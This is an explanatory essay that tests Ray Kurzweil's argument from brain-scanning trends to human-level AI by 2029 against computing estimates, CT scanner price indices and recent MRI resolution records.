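# Brain Scanning and Brain Reverse Engineering in Forecasts of Machine Intelligence

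## What brain scanning has to do with forecasts of machine intelligence

Brain scanning loosely refers to techniques that produce images, recordings or maps of a brain. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) treat progress in these techniques as evidence about when machines will reach human-level intelligence (matching people across most intellectual tasks). The best known is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that scanning improves exponentially, as computing does, and that this makes the date predictable. His argument extends older forecasts based only on the speed of computers.

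### From computing power to software

The older forecasting method is to estimate how many calculations per second a brain performs, then extend the trend in computer speed until it reaches that number. For example, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons (the brain's signalling cells) by 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals per second along each connection and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second and regarded as close to an upper limit. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated a much lower 10¹⁴ by comparing the retina with computer programs that find edges in images and scaling the result up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so speeds had to double about six times to reach Moravec's number.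 Bostrom assumed a doubling every 12 to 18 months and expected supercomputers to reach that number between 2004 and 2008.

The hardware in Bostrom's lower estimate arrived on time. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This does not refute his forecast, since he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and he expected the hardware for his higher estimate much later. But he had also written that superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, "requires software as well as hardware", and a trend in computer speed cannot be used to predict when the software will be ready.

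In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer already ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷, or 400 times the first figure. Carlsmith still declined to infer that AI matching the brain's performance was near, partly because memory and data transfer also limit a computer, and partly because his estimate assumes "the right software, which may be very hard to create".

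Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this objection. Moravec answered that computing power was the "pacing factor" for AI, meaning that progress depended mainly on hardware. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil called processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machine intelligence, and expected engineers to have largely mastered the software by 2029. They could write rules by hand, or let programs learn or evolve, but he thought they would ultimately succeed by using scans to imitate the human brain, the best working example of intelligence available.

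The main alternative to this plan is to train a program, using an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software "you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Training takes far more computation than running the finished program. ResNet-152, which recognises images, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. But where training works, enough computing power and data can produce the software without anyone having to study the brain.

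### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron receives signals on branching fibres and sends its own signal down another fibre. In vertebrates this signal is usually a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The fibre meets the next neuron at a synapse, a junction with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Maximilian Schons, 2025). A spike arriving there triggers the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike.

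Some nervous systems don't work this way. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), only a few neurons in the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans* seem to spike, and others pass on graded signals instead. The worm also relies heavily on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that alter how its neurons behave over seconds to hours. A full account of a brain would therefore need its wiring, its millisecond-by-millisecond activity and its chemistry.

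The animals that neuroscientists study most often have vastly different numbers of neurons. *C. elegans* has about 300. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps a fruit fly brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses between them. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) uses the common figure of about 70 million neurons for the mouse. That number depends on the strain. The same counting method gave only 50.5 million in a different strain, according to *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain*.

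The familiar estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is based on four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) used their average of 86.1 billion and standard deviation of 8.1 billion to calculate a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the population average. A second study, of five brains from women aged 71 to 84, gave 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap between the studies, so a fair range is 61 to 99 billion.

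### Three kinds of measurement

Some scanners work from outside the head of a living person. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain and tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises and falls with neural activity. Its voxels, the smallest units of volume in the image, measure about a cubic millimetre. According to Schons, each voxel averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp, can follow events lasting milliseconds but blends the signals of millions of neurons.

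To record single neurons, researchers push electrodes into the tissue, or they alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film the glow through a microscope. Electrodes record individual spikes in hundreds to thousands of neurons. The optical method has recorded about a million neurons in the outer layer of the mouse brain, though usually too slowly to separate one spike from the next. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment in any species that recorded more than 90% of a brain's neurons at once and distinguished their individual spikes.

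Mapping the wiring requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. A newer alternative, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until details as small as synapses are visible under a light microscope.

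A connectome is far more detailed than an fMRI scan. According to Schons, a wiring map needs voxels 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 10 nanometres, a cubic-millimetre fMRI voxel would hold 100,000 of them along each edge and 10¹⁵ in total. But an electron microscope can't replace fMRI, because it shows a brain that is no longer active.

Progress in scanning dead tissue also doesn't carry over to living tissue. Microscopists can take as long as they like to image a preserved brain, but a living mouse brain scatters so much light that they can make out individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider it difficult but possible to map the wiring of a whole mammal brain, but see no foreseeable way to record the activity of every neuron in a living one.

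### Price-performance and doubling time

Forecasters often compare technologies by price-performance, meaning how much of some output, such as calculations or mapped neurons, a fixed sum of money buys. Bostrom switched to this measure in 2000, reasoning that how much computing $100 million would buy mattered more than the speed of individual processors. When price-performance grows exponentially, it doubles at a fixed interval, called its doubling time. A cost that falls exponentially has a halving time instead.

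Kurzweil writes in his Scientific American essay that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Over a decade, a three-year doubling time would make a $1,000 computer about 10 times as fast, a two-year doubling time 32 times as fast, and a one-year doubling time 1,024 times as fast. A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years, and takes *T* × log₂ *F* years to grow *F*-fold.

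The same arithmetic gives the distance between the four species, taking 70 million neurons for the mouse and 86 billion for the human:

| Step | Increase in neurons | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worm to fruit fly | about 460-fold | 8.9 |
| Fruit fly to mouse | about 500-fold | 9.0 |
| Mouse to human | about 1,200-fold | 10.3 |

Going from a fly brain to a human brain takes about 19 doublings in the number of neurons. A technology whose capacity doubles every year would cover that in 19 years, and one that doubles every two years would take 38. An error in the doubling time therefore changes the forecast far more than uncertainty about the human neuron count, since 99 billion is only 0.7 of a doubling above 61 billion. The choice of unit can also have a large effect. Mouse neurons are larger and more intricate than fly neurons and take much longer to proofread, so a trend in neurons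 per dollar that held for flies may not hold for mice.

### Learning from a brain and copying one

Kurzweil distinguished two reasons for scanning a brain that require very different amounts of data. The first is to reverse engineer it, which means working out its principles of operation well enough to build a machine that uses them. Kurzweil thought engineers could do this without seeing every connection, because each region is highly redundant. He pointed to speech recognition, where engineers had already copied the brain's early stages of sound processing.

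Principles can come from very little data. In 1962 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published hypothetical wiring diagrams for the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight. They inferred the wiring from the responses of single neurons, without a connectome. *Neuronal “parts list” and wiring diagram for a visual system* recounts how those diagrams inspired convolutional networks, the image-recognising programs that eventually set off the boom in deep learning.

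Bostrom gave a reason to think that AI might need only a little more neuroscience. The cortex looks flexible. When experimenters routed visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom inferred that the brain may run on very few learning rules, perhaps two or three, together with a modest amount of starting structure. If so, engineers would not have to learn a separate inborn circuit for every human ability. He then made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscience would supply enough of the principles by about 2012. The ferret result suggests that a general learning procedure exists, but it doesn't show what the procedure is or how long neuroscientists will need to find it.

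The second reason is to copy a brain. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast it with simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either contain the memory or lack it.

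Bostrom called this kind of copying an extreme version of learning from the brain. Engineers would not have to understand how the whole brain thinks, but they would need far more data. Kurzweil's list of that data includes the locations, connections and contents of all the neurons and synapses, and he accepted that engineers would also have to understand how small regions of the brain work.

Trends in brain scanning can be extrapolated to a date only if there is a target to reach. Copying a human brain provides a rough target of about 86 billion neurons and their synapses, in whatever detail turns out to be necessary. But if the goal is to learn the brain's principles, nobody knows how many neurons researchers must record or map before they understand enough to build a machine on those principles, and more data of the same kind might not be enough.

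The strength of the argument from scanning therefore depends on what each curve measures (sharper images, more neurons recorded at once, or cheaper wiring maps), how fast it has risen, and over what period. It also depends on whether a faster rise would bring machine intelligence any sooner, since engineers can also produce the software by training it.

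## Kurzweil's argument from scanning curves to a date

Kurzweil made his case most fully in chapter 4 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The Singularity is his name for a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he placed it around 2045. In the chapter, he argues for an earlier milestone, a machine that passes the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people, and the computer passes if they can't tell which is which. Kurzweil's idea of human-level intelligence included artistic ability, creativity, moving through the physical world and responding properly to emotion.

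### The premises

At its strongest, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The resolution of brain scanners, in space and in time, doubles every year.
2. Bandwidth (how much data a scanner collects per second), price-performance and the speed of turning raw signals into images all grow at comparable rates.
3. These trends hold for scanners that work from outside the head, for those that need an opening in the skull, and for methods that destroy the brain.
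4. Once researchers have good data on a brain region, they soon build a working model of it.
5. By the 2020s, computers will be powerful enough to run models of all the regions together.
6. Therefore, a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029.

The argument is about reverse engineering, so it doesn't require a scan of every connection. Kurzweil also expected engineers to combine whatever they learned from the brain with methods that AI researchers had developed independently.

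Kurzweil expected supercomputers to be fast enough early in the 2010s and a $1,000 computer around 2020, but he wrote that the software would take about a decade longer. His 2029 date therefore depends mainly on how quickly researchers can scan and model the brain, rather than on computing power.

For scanners that work from outside the head, Kurzweil's annual doubling is in resolution per unit of volume. Twenty doublings would produce about a million times as many voxels in the same volume, but each voxel would be only about 100 times narrower. A one-millimetre fMRI voxel in 2005 would shrink to 10 micrometres by 2025, still 1,000 times too wide for a wiring map with 10-nanometre voxels. So even if Kurzweil's trend held, these scanners would not show synapses in time. He expected nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, to scan the brain from inside its capillaries during the 2020s.

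### Two computing estimates

Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to match what a brain does, and that copying a particular person's brain would take 10¹⁹.

Kurzweil reached the lower number by scaling up estimates for small parts of the nervous system. Moravec's comparison with the retina gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts, who had written software modelled on human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by 1,000 again gives 10¹⁴. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region involved in learning skills, needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which gives 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil then chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

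Kurzweil's higher estimate, 10¹⁹ calculations per second, is for copying one person's brain, which he called uploading. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 signals per second per connection, which gives roughly 10¹⁶ signals per second across the brain. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to capture the complicated behaviour of real neurons.

A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so if computing power doubles every year, the hardware for uploading would arrive about a decade later. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁹ calculations per second in the early 2030s, but he put uploading later than that for two other reasons. It needs a much more detailed scan, which he thought only nanobots could provide. Engineers would also have to know which details matter, such as whether to record the amount, position or shape of the molecules in a synapse. Kurzweil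 thought they could confirm this only by building a simulation of human intelligence that passes the Turing test. In his scheme, uploading therefore follows human-level machine intelligence and is not a way of reaching it. He called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading.

He also argued that errors in these estimates hardly matter. If the brain needs 1,000 times more computation than he thought, the Singularity would arrive about eight years late. Underestimating by a factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and by a factor of a billion, about 21. If computation doubled steadily every year, the delays would be 10, 20 and 30 years. Kurzweil's are shorter because he assumed that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

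### Which premises rest on data

The evidence in the book is much stronger for computing than for scanning:

| Claim | What the book offers | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial resolution doubles yearly | A chart for scanners that work from outside the head | Data, for one kind of scanning |
| Image reconstruction speeds up comparably | A chart | Data |
| Bandwidth and price-performance grow comparably | A statement | Assertion |
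| The trends hold for all kinds of scanning | Descriptions of single instruments | Assertion, with examples |
| Models soon follow data | Models of a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred | Examples, with no measured delay |
| Computers will be fast enough by the 2020s | Many charts of computing, plus the brain estimates | Data, extrapolated |

Neither of the two charts in the chapter's scanning section shows a price, which is a serious omission because the amount of brain data researchers collect depends on what it costs. If a new scanner resolves twice as many points but costs twice as much to run, a laboratory gets no more data for its money. The chart of reconstruction speed doesn't make up for this omission, because computers do the reconstruction and it can get faster without any improvement in the scanner.

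For living brains with the skull opened, Kurzweil's main example was a camera under development at the University of Pennsylvania. The first versions could film about 100 cells at once to a depth of 10 micrometres, and a future version was supposed to film 1,000 cells to a depth of 150 micrometres. For destructive scanning, he described a Carnegie Mellon University project to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres, and a machine at Texas A&M University that could scan a mouse brain at 250 nanometres in a month. These examples show that better instruments were on the way, but they can't establish a doubling time because each either describes a single instrument or compares a working camera with a planned one.

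The evidence that models soon follow data is also limited. Watts's software reproduces five parallel pathways of the hearing system and runs in real time, so researchers can turn some brain data into a useful program. But Kurzweil didn't measure how long that work took for each region he counted, or how much data it required. Hearing may also be an unusually easy case, since researchers know what sounds go in. For a region involved in planning, they would first have to work out what its incoming signals mean.

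### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects all these trends to continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes technology as an evolutionary process in which people use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress speeds up. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money, which makes it improve even faster.

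The essay includes a simple mathematical model of this for computing. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *aW*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so d*W*/d*t* = *bV*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, so both quantities grow exponentially. He then multiplies the growth of knowledge by spending on computers, *N*, which also grows exponentially. The growth rate becomes *abN* and rises over time, a pattern he calls double exponential growth.

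The model shows what follows from Kurzweil's assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are true. If each discovery helped less than the one before, so that computing power grew only with the square root of knowledge, the same equations without the spending term would make computing power grow linearly. The feedback is also more plausible for computers than for scanners. Engineers use computers to design better chips, but they don't use brain scans to design better scanners. Faster computers do improve scanners, but scanners also need better magnets, lasers and ways of cutting tissue.

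The best evidence for the law is the history of computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that it grew exponentially, with the growth rate itself increasing, through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

Kurzweil answers the objection that exponential growth always runs out by arguing that new methods replace old ones. He agrees that any single method follows an S-shaped curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. But as one method approaches its limit, he argues, researchers put more money into alternatives, and a new method takes over. In 2001 he expected engineers to reach the limit of shrinking transistors by 2019 and then continue the trend with three-dimensional circuits.

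The defence is persuasive for computing, where four such handovers had already happened and relays and chips can both be measured in calculations per second per dollar. It is weaker for brain scanning, because a new scanning method often measures something different. Electron microscopy, for example, works only on dead tissue, so it doesn't continue the fMRI curve. Computing's history also doesn't guarantee that a successor will arrive on time in another field.

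Kurzweil's later figures show that computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially after 2005, but more slowly than he had expected. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which is also the doubling time he now gives. In the 2005 book, he put the doubling time at about a year and falling. Even a constant one-year doubling time would have produced an increase of about 262,000 times over the same period.

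### The comparison with DNA sequencing

Kurzweil compares brain scanning with the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all the DNA in a human cell within 15 years. He says researchers had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and critics said the project would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly early.

At a constant speed, reading the whole genome would take 10,000 years. If the speed doubles every year, researchers have read (2ⁿ − 1)/10,000 of it after *n* years and finish in a little over 13. After seven years, more than half of that time, they have read only 1.3% of the genome, which is why the critics wrongly thought the project was hopeless.

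Prices also fell quickly. According to the 2005 book, the cost of reading one base pair, a single "letter" of DNA, dropped from about $10 in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004. That is a 500-fold fall, which means the cost halved about every 19 months. Kurzweil later reported that the cost of sequencing a human genome had dropped by another 99.997% since 2005. This works out to about 15 halvings in 18 years, or one every 14 months. The rate of improvement in sequencing therefore increased, as his law predicts, unlike the rate in computing.

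Colleagues often told Kurzweil that understanding the brain in detail would take a century or more, and he thought they were repeating the mistake of the genome project's critics. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a wiring map of the human brain just because progress looks slow today, since mapping the wiring, like sequencing the genome, has a fixed target.

It is less useful for predicting when researchers will understand how the brain works, which is what Kurzweil's 2029 date requires. The genome project only had to read the letters in order. In a book published two years after he says the project delivered its sequence, Kurzweil wrote that scientists were "only beginning to understand" how the genome controls its genes.

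### The charge of selected trends

DNA sequencing is also one of the most successful examples Kurzweil could have picked. In *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, Luke Muehlhauser suspected him of cherry-picking the many charts of exponential growth in the book's second chapter, and wrote that plenty of technologies had violated Kurzweil's law without being mentioned.

The review doesn't name any of these technologies, but readers suggested some in the comments. One example was crewed aircraft, whose speed record dated from 1976. Others listed nuclear power, drug discovery, agricultural yields and construction costs. Some of these examples are debatable, because what counts as stagnation depends on what you measure. One commenter answered that satellites had replaced the fastest spy planes, and another that cars had become much safer, though not much faster.

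A dispute about solar power in the same comments is closer to the problem with brain scanning. One reader objected that Kurzweil had based his forecast on the growth of total installed solar capacity instead of the amount of power a dollar buys. Another reader, more sympathetic to the forecast, said solar output per dollar doubles about every decade. Installed capacity can grow much faster than that if people spend more on panels. Similarly, brain scans can get sharper, or databases larger, because funders pay for bigger projects, even if each dollar buys little more data than before.

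Kurzweil had already partly answered the charge of selection in the 2005 book. His chart of milestones in evolution and technology combined 15 lists compiled by other people, and it still showed acceleration. For technologies, he pointed to the variety of his examples, such as disk storage, which improved exponentially even though its engineers worked at different companies from chipmakers and solved different technical problems. He also thought the law was easiest to test in information technologies, because they have well-defined measures such as calculations per second per dollar. His 2024 statement of the law refers specifically to information technologies, which would exclude aircraft and buildings.

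This narrower version of the law is easier to defend, but it's unclear whether brain scanning belongs in it. A scan is information, and storing and processing it gets cheaper as computers improve. But collecting it takes magnets, microscopes and preserved tissue, and turning it into a wiring map takes human proofreaders. The costs of these don't have to fall with the price of computing. Examples of stagnation elsewhere don't prove that scanning progress will slow down, but they do mean that Kurzweil can't use the law in place of the missing data on scanning costs.

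Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) similarly criticized his later work for ignoring the diversions and dead ends in the history of technology. This is slightly unfair, since his S-shaped curves allow any single method to reach a dead end, but he assumes that another method will always be ready to replace it.

### How the argument changed

Since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil has predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, but his explanation of how has changed considerably.

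In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil described two routes to the necessary software. Engineers could train large artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on networks of neurons, and eventually have them read all the world's literature. Or they could reverse engineer the brain, which he considered the most compelling option. He wrote that scanners were improving with each generation but gave no doubling time. He expected nanobots by about 2030.

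Two years later, Scientific American published an editorial sceptical of his views. In his letter of reply, *Planning A Head*, Kurzweil (2003) wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was improving exponentially in both space and time. He again gave no doubling time, and his only example was the Pennsylvania camera. For much of the letter he relied on the general law instead. A generation of technology then lasted five to eight years, so three decades at a constant pace would bring four to six generations. Kurzweil expected the pace to double every decade and so predicted a dozen. His 2005 book added the claim that scanning resolution doubles every year.

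Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* reduced the amount of brain data that his forecast required. In an interview about the book, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), he described the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, as about 300 million copies of a module of roughly 100 neurons, all running the same algorithm. In 2005 he had expected engineers to work through several hundred specialised regions. If most of human intelligence comes from one repeated module, they might need detailed scans of only a small piece of tissue, and the pace of improvement in scanning would matter less. Kurzweil acknowledged that his theory went against the usual view in neuroscience that different regions run different algorithms.

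The biggest change came after the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil attributes this success to cheaper computing and more training data. He recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 to see the Perceptron, a one-layer network that could recognise printed letters but often failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would solve the problem. Networks with many layers became practical only around the mid-2010s, and by 2016 a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing as in 1969. On this account, deep learning needed better hardware and more training data but did not depend on better brain scans.

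Kurzweil also writes that neural networks let engineers "solve problems without understanding them". In his 2005 argument, scanning was meant to provide that understanding. He still links neural networks closely to the brain, describing deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex. But he notes that the first neural networks were very abstract because their inventors didn't yet know in detail how real ones are organised.

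Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's date of 2029. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts collectively expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060, and reports that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date. He attributes the shift to surprising progress in AI, particularly in large language models. The forecasters' agreement gives some support to his date, but not to his argument from scanning. If a trained network passes the Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and the importance of cheap computing, but the software will have come from training, the route he ranked second in 2001.

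## Image resolution in the living brain, and scanning by nanobot

Kurzweil's only chart of scanning resolution covers scanners that work from outside the head. He claimed that their resolution doubles every year "per unit volume", so the width of a voxel halves only every three years. Ridley, in *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*, reported that Kurzweil had already told radiologists in June 2003, two years before the 2005 book, that resolution doubled every year and the speed of image reconstruction every 18 months. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect researchers to reverse engineer the brain within 25 years.

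### The sources of the curve

An endnote gives three sources for the claim: a 1990 book by the economist Manuel Trajtenberg about computed tomography (CT) scanners, the chief executive of the company Neuromed, and a 2000 paper about images of the human head from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. CT combines x-rays into an image of a slice through the body. MRI uses a strong magnet and radio waves to get a signal from the hydrogen in the body's water. Hospital MRI scanners usually have magnets of 1.5 or 3 teslas (the unit of magnetic field strength), but the scanner in the paper had an 8-tesla magnet.

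If the chart runs from early CT scanners to the 8-tesla machine, as these sources suggest, it combines different instruments rather than tracking one as it improved. CT shows how strongly tissue absorbs x-rays and structural MRI shows anatomy, so neither shows neural activity. The chart would also start with machines that hospitals could buy and end with a laboratory record, which would make it steeper than a chart of only hospital machines or only laboratory records.

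Even for one person, MRI resolution depends heavily on what researchers want to see. *Comprehensive ultrahigh resolution whole brain in vivo MRI dataset* collects more than ten years of scans of the same man. The smallest voxels are 0.15 mm wide for blood vessels, 0.25 mm for anatomy, 0.8 mm for the paths of nerve fibres and 1.8 mm for brain activity. A 1.8 mm voxel has 1,728 times the volume of a 0.15 mm voxel, or almost 11 doublings. Plotting an activity scan followed by a blood vessel scan could therefore appear to show almost 11 years of Kurzweil's trend without any improvement in the scanner.

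Slice thickness causes a similar problem. The title of the 8-tesla paper uses the term "2K x 2K" for the grid of pixels within a slice. Calculating resolution per unit volume also requires the slice thickness.

### What Trajtenberg measured

Neither of Kurzweil's scanning charts shows a price, but Trajtenberg's research was largely about prices. In *Product Innovations, Price Indices and the (Mis)Measurement of Economic Performance* (1989), he used data on CT scanner sales to estimate how much more value buyers got for their money each year.

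He started from a model of how buyers choose. Suppose scanner *i* has price *pᵢ* and its features, such as speed and resolution, are worth φ(*zᵢ*) to buyers. The share of buyers who choose it is then exp(φ(*zᵢ*) − α*pᵢ*), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the scanners on sale. The number α measures how strongly a higher price puts buyers off. Trajtenberg estimated φ and α from sales figures and used them to calculate the value to buyers of the whole range on sale:

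*W* = (1/α) ln Σ exp(φ(*zᵢ*) − α*pᵢ*)

The increase in *W* from one year to the next, Δ*W*, is the value of that year's innovation. Buyers would have been equally happy with the previous year's scanners if the new ones had cost Δ*W* more. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by a fraction Δ*W*/(Δ*W* + *p*), where *p* is the average price of the new scanners. In 1974, for example, Δ*W* was almost 12 times the average price, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 92%.

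Trajtenberg compared this index with two simpler ones, the unadjusted average price and a hedonic index. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how the price of a scanner with fixed features changes over time.

| Price index for CT scanners | 1973 | 1977 | 1982 | Average change per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment for quality | 10,000 | 17,450 | 25,940 | +11% |
| Hedonic | 10,000 | 3,850 | 2,730 | −13% |
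| Based on value to buyers | 10,000 | 15 | 7 | −55% |

The same machines became either much more expensive or more than a thousand times cheaper, depending on the index. Trajtenberg argued that the hedonic index misses a common kind of progress, in which manufacturers bring out better scanners at correspondingly higher prices. Body scanners improved in this way throughout the period.

Trajtenberg's preferred index fell from 10,000 to 7 in nine years, or about 10.5 halvings. On average that is slightly faster than one halving a year, which supports Kurzweil, but nearly all of the fall came at the beginning. The price halved about every five months until 1977, and after that the halving time was more than four years. Trajtenberg thought many high-tech products might follow this pattern, with the largest gains right after the invention. If so, a forecaster who extrapolates from a scanner's early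 years will greatly overestimate its later progress.

Kurzweil could reply that CT was one S-shaped curve and MRI the next, and Trajtenberg did write that CT gave way to MRI in the mid-1980s. However, the index measures what improvements were worth to hospitals, which bought scanners to diagnose patients. It doesn't measure voxels per dollar, let alone how much people learned per dollar about how the brain works. The index is good evidence that scanners' value for money can improve greatly and quickly, but not that resolution doubles every year.

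### Testing the forecast

The finest voxel that Kurzweil gave for fMRI in 2005 was 1 mm wide. On his trend, that width should have shrunk to 10 micrometres by 2025. This is a little less than the width of a typical neuron's cell body, so researchers would now be able to pick out single cells from outside the head.

The best structural images are far coarser than this. *T1-weighted in vivo human whole brain MRI dataset* (Lüsebrink, Sciarra and colleagues, 2017) describes a scan of a whole brain at 7 teslas with voxels 0.25 mm wide. *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T MRI* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) reports images with pixels 0.19 mm wide in slices 1 mm thick, made at the French research centre NeuroSpin with the most powerful scanner yet used on people.

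Functional images are coarser. Feinberg, Beckett and colleagues (2023), in *Next-generation MRI scanner*, reached 0.35 mm in part of the brain and 0.56 mm across all of it. Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, also used 0.35 mm voxels, at 10.5 teslas. Obriot, Amor and colleagues (2026), in *Human fMRI at 11.7T*, reported the first functional scans at 11.7 teslas, which covered the whole brain at 1.2 mm. They tested voxels down to 0.8 mm, but saw the experiment mainly as a check that the scanner could do fMRI reliably.

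| Scan | Voxel size (mm) | Volume (mm³) | Doublings from a 1 mm cube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil's trend for 2025 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 20 |
| Structural, 7 teslas (Lüsebrink and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.016 | 6.0 |
| Structural, 11.7 teslas (Boulant and colleagues) | 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 | 0.036 | 4.8 |
| Functional, part of the brain, 10.5 teslas (Knudsen and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.043 | 4.5 |
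| Functional, whole brain, 7 teslas (Feinberg and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| Functional, whole brain, 11.7 teslas (Obriot and colleagues) | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.8 |

Functional imaging has had 4.5 doublings since 2005, or one every four or five years. Even this rate is generous, because it compares an ordinary scan from 2005 with a record-setting one that covers only part of the brain.

The structural figures are harder to convert into a rate of improvement, because 1 mm was not the best resolution achieved by 2005. If the 8-tesla images from 2000 spanned about 20 centimetres, roughly the length of a head, their pixels were 0.1 mm wide. That is finer than the pixels in the 11.7-tesla images from 2024, although a fair comparison would need the slice thickness and noise of each image.

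Resolution has improved even less in ordinary research than in record-setting scans. According to *Multiscale characterization of the human claustrum from histology to MRI*, published in 2026, 0.5 mm is about the best resolution possible for structural scans of the whole brain in 15 minutes or less, and most published work still uses 1 mm. Feinberg and colleagues give 3 mm as the typical resolution for fMRI, the same as the coarse end of the range Kurzweil gave in 2005.

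### Why the voxels stopped shrinking so fast

The main obstacle to using smaller voxels is noise. A voxel's signal comes from the water inside it, so halving the voxel's width in each dimension cuts its volume and signal to an eighth. Researchers can compensate by scanning for longer and averaging, but this improves the signal-to-noise ratio only with the square root of scanning time. Keeping the same image quality on the same scanner therefore takes 8², or 64, times as long, which turns a five-minute scan into one of more than five hours.

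Scan time generally rises with the sixth power of linear resolution. Improving the resolution from 1 mm to 10 micrometres would make a scan take 100⁶, or a trillion, times as long, so a scan that takes one minute at 1 mm would take almost two million years.

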